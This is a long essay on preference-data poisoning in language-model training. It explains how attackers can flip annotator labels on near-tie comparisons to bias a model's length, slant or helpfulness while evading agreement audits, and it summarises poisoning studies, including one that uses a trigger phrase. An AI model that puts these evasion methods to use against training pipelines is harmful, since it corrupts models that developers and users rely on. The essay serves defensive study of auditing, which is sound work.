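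The researchers responded by publishing a slightly altered ranking. An attacker who copies it will vote differently from honest users, and the defender knows exactly how, so she can calculate a proper likelihood ratio for attacker versus honest user. More distortion made attackers easier to catch but made the published ranking less accurate.

The test regained its power because the defender knew something the attacker didn't. A developer collecting preference labels often has that advantage without publishing anything false, since hired annotators usually don't see each other's votes. An attacker who cannot estimate p will find it harder to imitate an honest record on the pairs she doesn't care about, although she can always judge those pairs honestly.

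### When the auditor knows less

Real auditors seldom know p. Often they can only compare an annotator's label with one other person's label on the same pair, which makes attackers much harder to detect on near-ties. Two honest annotators agree on the near-tie 50.5 percent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while an attacker who reverses every judgment agrees with an honest annotator 49.5 percent of the time. Because this difference is so small, the auditor needs about 23,000 labels, instead of the 230 needed when p is known. For the attacker who always votes with the minority, the number rises from 6 to about 760.

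Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a general formula for this problem. They consider a careless annotator who judges a share η of pairs properly and tosses a coin on the rest. If an expert checks her work, the probability that they agree on a pair is

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

Here p is the probability that a careful annotator chooses the first answer, and q is the probability that the expert does. On a near-tie both brackets are small and the formula multiplies them, so even an annotator who is careful every time agrees with the expert only slightly more than half the time.

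Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on any test, even one given p for every pair, and applied it to four public datasets, using preference models to estimate p. On three of them, telling a fully careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses required inspecting 100 to 500 labels, because most of the comparisons were close. On the fourth, where preferences were mostly clear, far fewer were enough. They point out that if an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, it is impractical for experts to inspect several hundred of them. Their annotators are careless rather than malicious, but a label on a near-tie is weak evidence of either fault.

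The other doubtful assumption is that honest annotators' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) models honest annotators this way, as does much of the work on crowdsourced labels, and defines adversaries as those who deviate from the model. The assumption is reasonable when annotators judge whether a photograph shows a cat. But a preference comparison has no true answer, and people who share a taste will agree across many pairs for reasons the model leaves out.

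An honest annotator who likes brevity might choose the shorter answer 80 percent of the time. A test comparing this rate with the expected 50 percent would reach a likelihood ratio of 100 after about 24 labels. Ville's inequality wouldn't prevent this, because it limits false alarms only for honest annotators who vote as the auditor assumed. The test would correctly show that this annotator differs from the average, but the auditor would be wrong to take that as a sign of dishonesty.

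Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two preference datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The honest majority that an auditor would compare annotators against therefore depends partly on which annotators she includes.

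### The sincere and the paid annotator

Better estimates of p and more labels would eventually solve most of these problems. But they would not help distinguish an annotator who sincerely prefers short answers and always chooses them from one who has no opinion about length but always chooses them because somebody pays her to.

The two women, one malicious and one honest, give identical labels on every pair. Each label is equally probable from either of them, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many labels are collected, and the labels can't show which woman is malicious. This is true whether the pairs are near-ties or clear. Repeat questions can separate firm preferences from uncertain ones, but they don't help here because both women repeat their answers.

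Economists have faced a similar problem in studying elections. In *Do Voters Vote Ideologically?*, Degan and Merlo (2008) studied the hypothesis that people always vote for the candidate closest to their own views. They showed that data on how individuals vote in a single election can never refute this hypothesis, however many candidates run, but that data on how the same people vote in several elections potentially can.

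Some sincere taste will always explain a single label, but a long record of labels can rule out a particular taste. If an annotator says she likes short answers but favours them only when the long answer criticises a certain company, her labels contradict her account of herself. They still don't prove that anyone paid her, since a sincere fondness for the company would explain them equally well. The auditor can keep ruling out explanations, but if a paid annotator follows a simple rule that a person could plausibly follow sincerely, an honest explanation will always remain.

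The leaderboard study reaches the same limit. An attacker with enough money could hire many users to submit legitimate votes, and the researchers consider this almost infeasible to prevent. If these users vote honestly, none of their votes is a flip, but the attacker has still manipulated the result by choosing who votes.

Only evidence from outside the labels can distinguish a sincere annotator from one paid to choose a particular label. A transfer of money, a message with instructions, or a set of accounts that all log in from one device would be far more probable if someone had organised the labels. The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) has separate bans on faking reviews and on buying positive or negative ones. As the FTC describes it, businesses may not offer compensation on condition that a review expresses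 a particular sentiment. An investigator who finds such an offer doesn't need to work out whether the reviewer liked the product. The rule covers consumer reviews, not annotators' labels, but a developer could put the same prohibition in annotators' contracts.

Identical labels have the same effect on the trained model, whatever the annotators' motives. The developer still has a reason to care about motives, because she wants a sincere taste for short answers to count in proportion to how many people share it, and a paid campaign makes that taste look more common than it is. Choosing annotators at random from a known population and limiting how many labels each can submit would reduce that distortion, even if she never learned which annotators the campaign had paid.

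### What annotators can say about their own labels

An auditor might also ask an annotator why she chose an answer. A confession would be strong evidence of malice, because few honest annotators would make one, but a good explanation would be only weak evidence of honesty.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for the justification showed the answer the participant had rejected, under a heading that said she had selected it. Participants did not object in 91 percent of these 200 trials (95 percent confidence interval 86 to 94 percent). Their justifications were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and timing. One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. She then saw the other answer, which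 wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

If people can sincerely defend choices they never made, an annotator's fluent defence of a choice doesn't show that the choice was honest. Someone paid to favour an answer should be able to defend it just as convincingly.

The same finding complicates the case of an insider who alters stored labels. A dishonest annotator can always claim that a label was her real opinion. When an insider alters an honest annotator's label, that annotator can say it isn't the one she gave, but without an untouched copy of the original labels, the auditor has to rely on her memory.

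Wu's participants couldn't reliably recognise their own choices moments after making them. At that point they saw only one of the two answers, so an auditor who showed both might get better results. But she would be collecting a new judgment more than a memory, and on near-ties a new judgment may be very weak evidence of tampering. Suppose each annotator is unsure and chooses the more popular answer 55 percent of the time whenever asked. Annotators will then contradict their own unaltered labels 49.5 percent of the time and altered ones 50.5 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. If they hold firm views, they will contradict nearly every altered label, even on a pair that splits the population evenly. Asking annotators about their labels is therefore most useful on pairs where individuals are certain but the group is divided.

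### One label and a whole campaign

An auditor can prove that an annotator is malicious without being able to prove that any particular label is a lie. Suppose an attacker always votes for the less popular answer and has labelled 500 near-ties for which the auditor knows p. Her record as a whole is enough to show that she is attacking, but she would have honestly chosen the less popular answer on about 225 of those pairs, and the auditor cannot tell from the labels which ones. On clear pairs the ambiguity mostly disappears, because about 450 of the 500 votes would reverse her honest choice.

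Survey researchers use the same arithmetic to protect people who answer embarrassing questions. In a technique that dates from 1965, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers honestly if it lands heads, and says "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands tails. A person whose true answer is "yes" is only twice as likely to say "yes" as a person whose true answer is "no", so no individual answer is incriminating. If 60 percent of a large sample say "yes", the researcher can still infer that the true answer is "yes" for about 20 percent of the sample.

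A campaign can also spread its labels over many accounts, so that each account's record is too short to be strong evidence. Suppose 10,000 honest accounts each label five pairs and have no preference for shorter or longer answers. By chance, about 312 of them will choose the shorter answer every time, give or take 17. Fifty hired accounts that do the same would bring the total to about 362. Chance alone would produce a total that high roughly twice in a thousand times. The auditor would have good reason to suspect a campaign but little reason to suspect any given account, since six out of seven accounts with that record would be honest. In practice, she would need an earlier, trusted sample to estimate how many honest people choose the shorter answer every time, because some of them prefer brevity.

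Deleting all 362 accounts would remove the campaign along with more than 300 honest people. With information that links the hired accounts, such as a shared device or payment method, the auditor could combine their 250 labels into a single record. The leaderboard study recommends requiring users to log in and limiting how many votes each account can cast. These measures force an attacker to obtain more accounts, which makes the campaign more expensive, but they don't make a single vote easier to judge.

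## What flips on near-ties change in the trained model

A malicious label that nobody can identify is still harmless if it doesn't change the trained model. The fourth premise is that flips on near-ties can change it. The obvious objection is that if two answers are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the developer records as the winner, because a model that learns to give the slightly worse answer is only slightly worse. On this view, an attacker who flipped near-ties to avoid detection would do little or no damage.

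### When a reversed label does no harm

The objection is right about random flips. Suppose honest annotators split exactly 50–50 on each of 1,000 pairs, the developer collects one label per pair, and someone reverses 100 labels chosen at random. Each reversed label was equally likely to favor either response and still is, so a model trained on either set of labels would learn the same thing, apart from chance.

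When the preference probability p is above one half, random flips do some damage, but the least on near-ties. Reversing a random share f of the labels lowers p to p − f(2p − 1). With 5 percent of labels reversed, the near-tie's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.545 and its reward gap from 0.20 to 0.18, while the clear pair's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.86 and its reward gap from 2.20 to 1.82. Random flips weaken preferences the model would have learned anyway, but they don't create new ones.

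The objection also holds when two answers nearly tie because they are nearly the same. If they differ only by a comma, a model can learn almost nothing from either label.

### When flips share a direction

Suppose that each of the 1,000 pairs has a longer and a shorter answer, and that honest annotators don't care about length, so the longer answer wins about 500 times. An attacker then reverses 100 of the labels that favoured the shorter answer, so the longer answer wins about 600 times. For each reversed label, half of all honest annotators would also have chosen the longer answer.

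Training fits a reward model's scores to whatever properties of the answers predict the winner, rather than storing 1,000 separate verdicts. Length is now one of those properties. If nothing else predicts the winner, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(600/400), or about 0.41 in favour of the longer answer, whereas the honest labels implied a gap of zero. The model will apply this bias towards longer answers to every prompt, including prompts that no annotator saw.

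Equally good answers can differ widely in length, tone or viewpoint, so flipping their labels can still change what the model learns. On a disputed political question, two answers may be nearly tied because each pleases half the public. Flipping one such label does little, but consistently flipping labels in favour of one side would teach the model that side's slant.

The shared direction also gives the auditor a pattern to detect. The number of wins in 1,000 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 wins is more than six standard deviations above the expected 500. The 100 random reversals would not produce such an excess. A campaign has to change some pattern in the labels to change what the model learns.

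### Why closeness doesn't shrink the shift

In log-linear DPO, the simple setting where Yang and colleagues found the constant gradient shift, a flip on a near-tie has no less force than a flip on a clear pair. The proof takes only a few lines.

Each answer has a list of numerical features, and the policy has a list of weights, θ. Let v be the features of the recorded winner minus those of the loser. The margin by which the policy currently favours the recorded winner is

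z = β(θ·v − b)

where b is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the starting model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the margin into a probability for the recorded label, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and the gradient of the loss, −ln σ(z), with respect to the weights is

g = −β(1 − σ(z))v

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the label pushes them towards the winner's features with strength β(1 − σ(z)).

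A flip makes the winner the loser, which turns v into −v and z into −z. Because 1 − σ(−z) equals σ(z), the new gradient is

g′ = βσ(z)v

and the change is

g′ − g = βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv

The margin has dropped out, so the shift is the same whatever the policy currently predicts.

| Probability the policy gives the honest label | Honest push lost | False push gained | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
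| 0.55 | 0.45β | 0.55β | β |
| 0.90 | 0.10β | 0.90β | β |

Every value in the table multiplies the feature difference v. On a near-tie, about half of the effect of a flip comes from losing an honest label that the policy was still learning from. On a clear pair, nearly all of the effect comes from the false label, because the policy had little left to learn from the honest one. Yang and colleagues report a similar constant shift for reward models that are linear in their features.

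Flips on near-ties and on clear pairs can shift the model equally far, but they push it in different directions. Suppose annotators value warmth and brevity equally, at one point of reward per unit. Answer A is warmer by 1.0 and answer B is shorter by 0.8, so the reward gap is 0.2 and the pair is a near-tie. A flip in favour of B pushes the model towards brevity and away from warmth. On a clear pair, A might be warmer by 1.0 and shorter by 1.2, for a gap of 2.2, and a flip would push the model away from both qualities. Measured in the annotators' reward points, the flip on the clear pair pushes eleven times as hard against what they want.

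Flipping near-ties therefore does little for an attacker who wants a model that is worse by everyone's standards, but much more for one who wants to change how the model weighs one quality against another. The flips also affect predictions for pairs that aren't near-ties. If enough flips lowered the weight on warmth from 1.0 to 0.6, then for two answers that differ only by one unit of warmth, the predicted chance that the warmer one wins would fall from 73 to 65 percent.

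### An experiment with close pairs

The most direct test of the fourth premise is an old one, from 2023. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, describes an attack called RankPoison, which they tried on LLaMA-7B, an early and fairly small language model from Meta. They used a public safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs of answers, with labels recording which answer in each pair is less harmful. The simulated attacker wanted longer answers, which cost users more when a provider charges by length. She flipped 5 percent of the labels, choosing only pairs where the longer answer had lost and favoring those with large differences in length.

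The attack flipped labels only on pairs whose two responses got similar scores from a reward model trained on clean labels. For these pairs, that model assigns the flipped label about the same probability as the original. Wang and colleagues also ran the attack without this restriction and compared both versions with a baseline they called random flipping.

| | Clean labels | Flips on close pairs | Flips without the restriction | "Random" flips |
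|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | n/a | 73.1% | 82.4% | 57.1% |
| Average answer length, in tokens (word fragments) | 63 | 86 | 116 | 74 |
| Test pairs on which the reward model chose the safer answer | 69.92% | 68.95% | 65.76% | 69.86% |
| Harmful outputs, as rated by a separate model | 7.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 13.7% |

Flips on close pairs clearly made the chatbot's answers longer. The attacked model gave the longer answer on 73.1 percent of prompts, while two models with the same habits would each do so about half the time. Restricting the flips to close pairs weakened the attack, with average length rising by 23 tokens instead of 53, but it also reduced the side effects. The reward model's safety accuracy fell by about one percentage point instead of four, and the share of harmful outputs rose by 2.5 points instead of 9.3. These results fit the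 view that flipping a near-tie changes a trade-off without contradicting what annotators agree on. A revised version of the paper, *RLHFPoison* (2023), describes the same pattern.

The safety figures are harder to interpret because the baseline also favoured longer answers. It flipped labels at random, but only among pairs where the longer answer had lost, and it made the model's answers somewhat longer. The reward model's accuracy barely moved, from 69.92 to 69.86 percent, while the share of harmful outputs nearly doubled, so a developer who monitored only that accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

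A second experiment, in which the attacker flipped labels only on questions beginning with "How", supports the same conclusion. On all other questions the reward model's safety accuracy went up slightly, from 69.72 to 70.09 percent, while harmful outputs rose from 8.5 to 14.3 percent. Wang and colleagues warn that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a safer chatbot. The small loss of accuracy in the restricted attack is therefore weak evidence that it did little harm. The harmful outputs are better evidence, but the paper gives only one figure for each condition, with no margin of error.

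It is also unclear whether honest annotators would have split on the close pairs. The attacker drew from the quarter of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, but the paper doesn't report how small those gaps were. The clean reward model scored the safer answer higher only 70 percent of the time, so some gaps may have been small because the model scored those pairs badly. Zhang and colleagues found that a small predicted gap doesn't indicate which pairs people disagree on. The experiment shows that flipping pairs a reward model scores as close can change the chatbot, but it only suggests that flips which wouldn't surprise people could do the same.

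The attack also needed many labels. Five percent of the 330,000 labels is about 16,500, and flipping 1 percent did not make the answers longer. With the restriction in place, the attacker needed 3 percent, or about 10,000 labels, far more than one annotator is likely to supply. (Wu and colleagues' attack on safety data succeeded with 0.3 percent, but it only had to promote a single answer.) She could also pick pairs from the whole dataset, whereas a hired annotator sees only her assigned pairs. And she needed a clean reward model, which Wang and colleagues admit is hard to obtain in practice.

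When the attacker flipped more than 5 percent of the labels, the restricted attack became less effective at lengthening answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking choice of close pairs, since an attacker who flips more of them has to include ones that differ less in length.

### Lowering one quality while the total stays level

Length is a fairly harmless target, but Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, tried to make 22 language models less helpful, truthful, honest or able to follow instructions. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores every answer on these four qualities. For each quality, they looked for pairs whose answers had nearly the same overall score but differed widely on that quality. They then reversed the labels on 5 percent of the data, about 3,100 pairs, so that the answer with less of that quality won.

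In the attack on helpfulness, the original winners had an average overall score of 14.35 and the new winners 14.15. On helpfulness alone, the averages were 4.34 and 2.43. The new winners were almost as good overall because they made up most of the difference on the other three qualities. These pairs were unusually close for this dataset. In the training data as a whole, the winners' average scores on the four qualities add up to about 4.2 points more than the losers'.

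Fu and colleagues trained the models with DPO and scored their answers with a separate reward model. The results for Meta's Llama-3-8B were typical in that some qualities suffered much more than others.

| Quality under attack | Clean model's score | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 64 | 16 |
| Instruction-following | 67 | 20 |
| Truthfulness | 71 | 57 |
| Honesty | 71 | 64 |

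Across all 22 models, attacks on helpfulness lowered the score by 21 to 58 points, and attacks on honesty by 0.2 to 12.

These drops are much larger than an annotator could expect to cause with the same number of flips, because the researchers also changed the prompts. They added a short fixed phrase to every prompt whose label they reversed, and measured the scores after the attack only on prompts containing that phrase. On ordinary prompts, the models behaved almost normally. An annotator who controls only the labels can't add a phrase, and honest labels on similar prompts would counteract her flips. In this experiment, the attacker supplied nearly every label on prompts with the phrase. *PoisonBench* is good evidence that pairs with nearly equal total scores can teach a model to give up one particular quality, but it doesn't show how much flipping 5 percent of the labels would change a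 model's answers to everyday questions.

Equal overall scores also don't mean that annotators would split evenly. People who care mainly about helpfulness would easily have chosen the original winner, and if most people are like that, these pairs had a clear winner from the start.

In a test on another dataset, a variant of DPO designed to correct for random flips did not protect helpfulness. The helpfulness score fell by 37.7 points, compared with 37.2 for ordinary DPO. This would be expected if the damage comes from the flips' shared direction, which a correction for random errors doesn't address.

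### How many flips an attack needs

Experiments can show that a given number of flips was enough for one attack, but working out how many any attack would need takes theory, which can do this at least for simple models. When training finishes, the pushes from all the labels and the penalty for moving away from the starting model balance. At the weights the attacker wants, the honest labels and the penalty leave a net pull away from those weights. Her attack succeeds exactly when the changes her flips make to the labels' pushes add up to cancel that pull.

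Yang and colleagues use this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack* to derive a minimum number of flips. They scale the features so that two answers can differ by at most 2, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. If the pull has size G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and a pull of 30, the attacker needs at least 150 flips. A more ambitious target usually requires a stronger pull, which raises the minimum.

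The minimum assumes that every flip pushes in exactly the right direction with full force. Real pairs differ in many ways, so their shifts partly miss each other. Yang and colleagues measure this with μ, the greatest similarity in direction between any two pairs' shifts, which is 0 if all of them are at right angles and 1 if at least two lie along the same line. If B is the largest shift that any single flip can cause, K flips can never produce a combined shift greater than

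B√(K + μK(K − 1))

With 100 flips and B = 0.2, the combined shift is at most 20 if μ is 1, about 9.1 if μ is 0.2, and 2 if μ is 0. An attacker limited to 100 flips must fail whenever the pull exceeds this limit by more than the error she can tolerate. Random flips have less effect than directed ones because a hundred pushes in unrelated directions accomplish about as much as ten in the same direction.

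A developer could compute this limit for her own dataset, but it can only rule out an attack. If the pull is below the limit, an attack may or may not exist, and determining which is computationally intractable in general. Yang and colleagues did recover successful attacks in real preference data, but they had planted the solutions themselves. In one test they chose 7 of 50 comparisons and computed the target that flipping those seven would produce. Their algorithms found the flips, and the retrained policy ended up about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. The test confirms that flips chosen by this method steer the policy as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could reach a target they actually want.

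*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* studies how to produce a given reward model with the fewest label flips. When the features are fixed and training only adjusts their weights, the labels affect the result through a single sum that weights each label by the difference in features between the two responses. Sets of flips that change this sum by the same amount produce the same reward model. If length were the only feature, one flip on a pair that differs by 300 words would have the same effect as three flips on pairs that differ by 100.

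The fewer features the reward model has relative to the number of pairs, the more of these substitutes exist, and the more an attacker can reduce the label changes needed by choosing among them. The paper's exact bounds assume that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label by any fraction, but a real dataset with one label per pair allows only whole flips.

An auditor can't work backwards from a distorted model to the false labels, because many different sets of flips, some on near-ties and others on clear pairs, could have produced the same distortion.

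The preference probability p appears in neither the cost of a single flip nor the limit on what K flips can do together. A developer who believes her other checks would catch flips on clear pairs could therefore recalculate the limit using only the near-ties. If the two responses in each near-tie have similar features, or if their differences are unrelated from one pair to the next, the new limit may be low enough to rule out the attacks she worries about. If thousands of the near-ties differ mainly in length, or mainly in political slant, it probably won't be.

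## Checking annotators by their agreement with others

If a developer counts only near-ties when she estimates how far an attacker could push her model, she is relying on other checks to catch flips on clear pairs. A common one is the agreement audit. If the audit flags labels only by how improbable they look, as the third premise holds, it should catch flips on clear pairs and miss those on near-ties. How well it works in practice depends on what the auditor counts and how much she knows about each pair.

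### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that two people who click at random on a two-way choice still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept her overall habits, such as choosing the first answer half the time, but ignored the content of the answers.

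Suppose the developer balances the order of the answers, so that the more popular one comes first on half the pairs. Honest annotators then choose the first answer half the time, and chance agreement is ½. Two of them agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², so

κ = (p² + (1 − p)² − ½) / ½ = (2p − 1)²

An attacker who reverses every judgment agrees with an honest annotator with probability 2p(1 − p), and the same calculation gives a kappa of −(2p − 1)².

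| | Near-ties (p = 0.55) | Clear pairs (p = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators: raw agreement | 50.5% | 82% |
| Two honest annotators: kappa | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Honest annotator and attacker: raw agreement | 49.5% | 18% |
| Honest annotator and attacker: kappa | −0.01 | −0.64 |

Careful, honest annotators produce a kappa close to zero on near-ties. An auditor who required a kappa of, say, 0.4 on these comparisons would fail every annotator.

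The balanced order matters because if the more popular answer always came first, kappa would be zero even on clear pairs. Two honest annotators would each choose the first answer with probability p, so they would agree exactly as often as expected by chance from those rates.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if labels from the whole dataset were paired at random. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it can handle any number of annotators and missing labels. For two-way labels in balanced order, alpha on a large dataset is (2p − 1)², the same as kappa, so switching to alpha doesn't help the auditor with near-ties.

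### A record of 100 labels

Real workloads mix the two kinds of pair. Suppose an annotator labels 30 near-ties and 70 clear pairs, and the auditor counts how often she chose the answer that most honest annotators prefer. An honest annotator's expected count is

30 × 0.55 + 70 × 0.90 = 79.5

with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.55 × 0.45 + 70 × 0.90 × 0.10), or about 3.7. Now suppose an attacker reverses 30 of her judgments, and the auditor flags anyone who matches the majority 72 times or fewer, which is about two standard deviations below the honest average.

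| Annotator | Average matches in 100 | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 79.5 | 3% |
| Reverses all 30 near-ties | 76.5 | 14% |
| Reverses 30 of the clear pairs | 55.5 | Nearly 100% |

Reversing the near-ties lowers the attacker's number of matches with the majority by three, to 76. This drop is less than one standard deviation, and about one honest annotator in five would score 76 or lower by chance. Reversing the same number of clear pairs lowers her score by 24, which puts her more than six standard deviations below the average. An attacker who uses the near-ties to promote short answers is even harder to detect. If the shorter answer is the popular one on half of them, she matches the majority 78 times on average.

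The audit would catch an attacker who knew the less popular answer on every near-tie and always chose it, because she would match the popular answer only 63 times. But the auditor would need to know the popular answer too. If the auditor has only three other honest labels per pair and treats their majority as the popular answer, this attacker appears to match it on about 13 of the 30 near-ties, compared with 15 for an honest annotator. An attacker who reverses her own judgments on the near-ties falls half a match short of the honest average. On clear pairs, three labels nearly always identify the popular answer, so 30 reversals still reduce the number of matches by about 23.

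### Questions with known answers

Developers can also mix in test questions whose answers they already know. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), a paper on crowdsourcing with dishonest workers, calls a collection of these a gold set and points out that it makes little sense for tasks with several equally good answers. A near-tie is such a task, and 45 percent of honest annotators would fail one used as a test question. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) describes test questions as "unambiguous cases", which for preference comparisons means clear pairs.

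Suppose the test has 20 clear pairs and the pass mark is 15. About 99 percent of honest annotators pass, compared with 2 percent of people who click at random. An attacker who reverses every label has almost no chance of passing. An attacker who reverses only near-ties passes as often as an honest annotator because she answers clear pairs honestly, and she doesn't need to recognise the test questions to do this. A pass is therefore evidence against spam and indiscriminate sabotage, but not evidence about how the annotator treats near-ties.

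The malicious annotator has to recognise the near-ties, and her own opinion is an imperfect guide, since she may find a pair clear when the population is divided, or close when most people agree. If she mistakes clear pairs for near-ties, some of her flips will be on pairs where the audit can detect them.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Most statistical methods for combining crowd labels derive from a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has a true answer and that each annotator has fixed error rates. In the simplest version, the one-coin model, annotator w gives the correct answer with probability r on every item, as if she tossed the same biased coin each time.

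Nobody knows the true answers or the error rates at the start, so a program estimates them in turn. It first takes the majority answer on each item as a guess and calculates how often each annotator disagrees with those guesses. Then it re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The vote of an annotator with reliability r has a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)). If an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses A and two with reliabilities of 0.6 choose B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the estimated answer is A even though the majority chose B.

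These models work well against open sabotage. Someone who is wrong 90 percent of the time gets a weight of −2.2, so her votes count against the answers she picks and are as useful as votes from someone who is right 90 percent of the time. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts and added up to 40 saboteurs. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate when saboteurs made up about 35 percent of the pool, although their results varied more from run to run. A weighted majority vote did worse than a plain one once saboteurs reached about 30 percent.

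The model does little to discount flips confined to near-ties, because it gives each annotator a single reliability for all pairs. With enough labels to identify the popular answers, it would estimate reliability in the 100-label record at about 0.795 for the honest annotator and 0.765 for the near-tie attacker. The attacker's votes would carry only 13 percent less weight than the honest annotator's. The model would apply the 76.5 percent rate to near-ties, where she actually picks the popular answer 45 percent of the time. Her honest labels on clear pairs raise her estimated reliability, which gives her more influence on the pairs she falsifies.

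Recent versions can have the same limitation. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, with a row for every true quality level but no term for an item's difficulty. It converts the human preferences in MT-Bench, one of its datasets, into "incorrect", "partial" and "correct". The method keeps the probability of each level instead of choosing one, so a disputed item can receive partial credit. This suits its purpose of ranking AI systems regardless of who labeled them, but it doesn't help an auditor find an annotator who behaves differently on close calls.

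### Research on deliberate attackers

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) drop the assumption that bad workers err at random. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, they assume that most workers are honest and look for those whose labels conflict with everyone else's. Where the correct label is a matter of opinion, they define it as the majority view.

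In their simpler method, whenever a task receives both possible labels, the workers who chose each label share one unit of penalty equally. A worker's score is her average penalty over all her tasks. If 100 people judge the near-tie and split 55 to 45, each person in the minority receives a penalty of 1/45 and each person in the majority receives 1/55, so the penalty for dissent is about 1.2 times the penalty for agreement. On the clear pair, with a 90–10 split, it is nine times as large. These ratios equal the likelihood ratios for a single dissenting label, comparing an attacker who reverses every judgment with an honest worker. The method therefore penalizes dissent less where honest people disagree more, without requiring an estimate of p, but for the same reason it has little power to detect flips on near-ties.

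On five real crowdsourcing datasets, removing up to ten workers flagged by the researchers' methods raised the accuracy of the final labels by 9.8 percent on average. But the simpler method can fail completely against attackers who coordinate. If three attackers all give a pair one label and two honest annotators give it the other, the method penalizes each honest annotator by ½ and each attacker by only ⅓. The researchers designed a second method to resist such strategies, but they also proved that k attackers who know everyone's labels can choose their own so that no method can tell them from k honest workers except by guessing. This holds even if honest workers never make a mistake, and honest disagreement would make it easier still for attackers to hide.

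Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half the workers to collude in any way they like. Their method uses an exact formula for how often two workers agree. If their average error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of agreement is

1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + 2ε₁ε₂ + 2C

where C is the covariance of their error rates across tasks, a measure of whether both tend to err on the same tasks. C is zero for any worker who follows the one-coin model, so nonzero values expose workers who don't. The method needs slightly more than half the workers to follow that model and to be right more often than wrong.

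Preference data break this condition even when every annotator is honest. If a vote for the less popular answer counts as an error, honest annotators err 45 percent of the time on near-ties and 10 percent on clear pairs, so their errors are concentrated on the same pairs. With the 30–70 mix, their average error rate is 20.5 percent. If that rate were the same on every pair, two honest annotators would agree 67.4 percent of the time, but they actually agree 72.6 percent. The extra agreement comes from the mix of close and clear pairs, and a method that treated it as evidence of collusion would flag everyone. The attacker who reverses near-ties agrees with an honest annotator 72.3 percent of the time, 0.3 points less than two honest annotators agree with each other.

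Related methods, known as truth discovery, give more weight to workers who usually stay close to the majority. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, note that most of these methods assume all workers mean well, and show that attackers can exploit this when workers submit numerical ratings. One of their defences divides the workers into groups, averages each group's ratings and takes the median of the averages, so a few extreme ratings have little effect. An auditor can expect less from this approach on near-ties, because a vote for the less popular answer is not extreme.

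### Allowing for how close each pair is

A better audit compares each label with the disagreement expected on that pair. If p is the probability that an honest annotator picks the popular answer, the auditor scores a match with that answer as 1 − p and a mismatch as −p, then adds up the scores. An honest annotator's total is zero on average, whatever mix of pairs she receives. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) already took a similar approach, modelling a worker's accuracy on each task as depending on the difference between her skill and the task's difficulty.

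This adjustment corrects two mistakes that raw counts can lead to. An honest annotator who receives 70 near-ties and 30 clear pairs should match the majority about 65.5 times, but an auditor who expected the usual 79.5 would think her count was almost four standard deviations too low. An attacker who receives 100 clear pairs and reverses 13 of them matches about 79.6 times, which looks ordinary as a raw count. An honest annotator with the same workload would match 90 times, so the attacker's adjusted score is about 3.5 standard deviations below zero.

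The adjustment helps less on near-ties. Reversing one still lowers the expected score by only 0.10, but the auditor can now examine near-ties separately, without the random variation from the clear pairs. To limit both missed attackers and false accusations to 1 percent, the auditor needs about 3,300 labels when using a raw count over the whole record. Counting only near-ties requires about 540 near-tie labels, which an annotator with this mix of pairs would reach after about 1,800 labels in total.

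All this assumes that the auditor knows p and the popular answer. If she estimates them from a few labels, she should at least leave out the label she is checking, since otherwise an attacker's label affects the estimates used to check it. Colluding attackers can still shift the estimates for one another. Difficulty scores can also help an attacker. As Fleisig and colleagues explain, CrowdTruth, a popular set of measures, lowers a worker's quality score less for disagreement on ambiguous items. That is fair to honest annotators, but it makes the penalty smallest on the items where a careful attacker would flip labels.

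### Testing for a lean and pooling accounts

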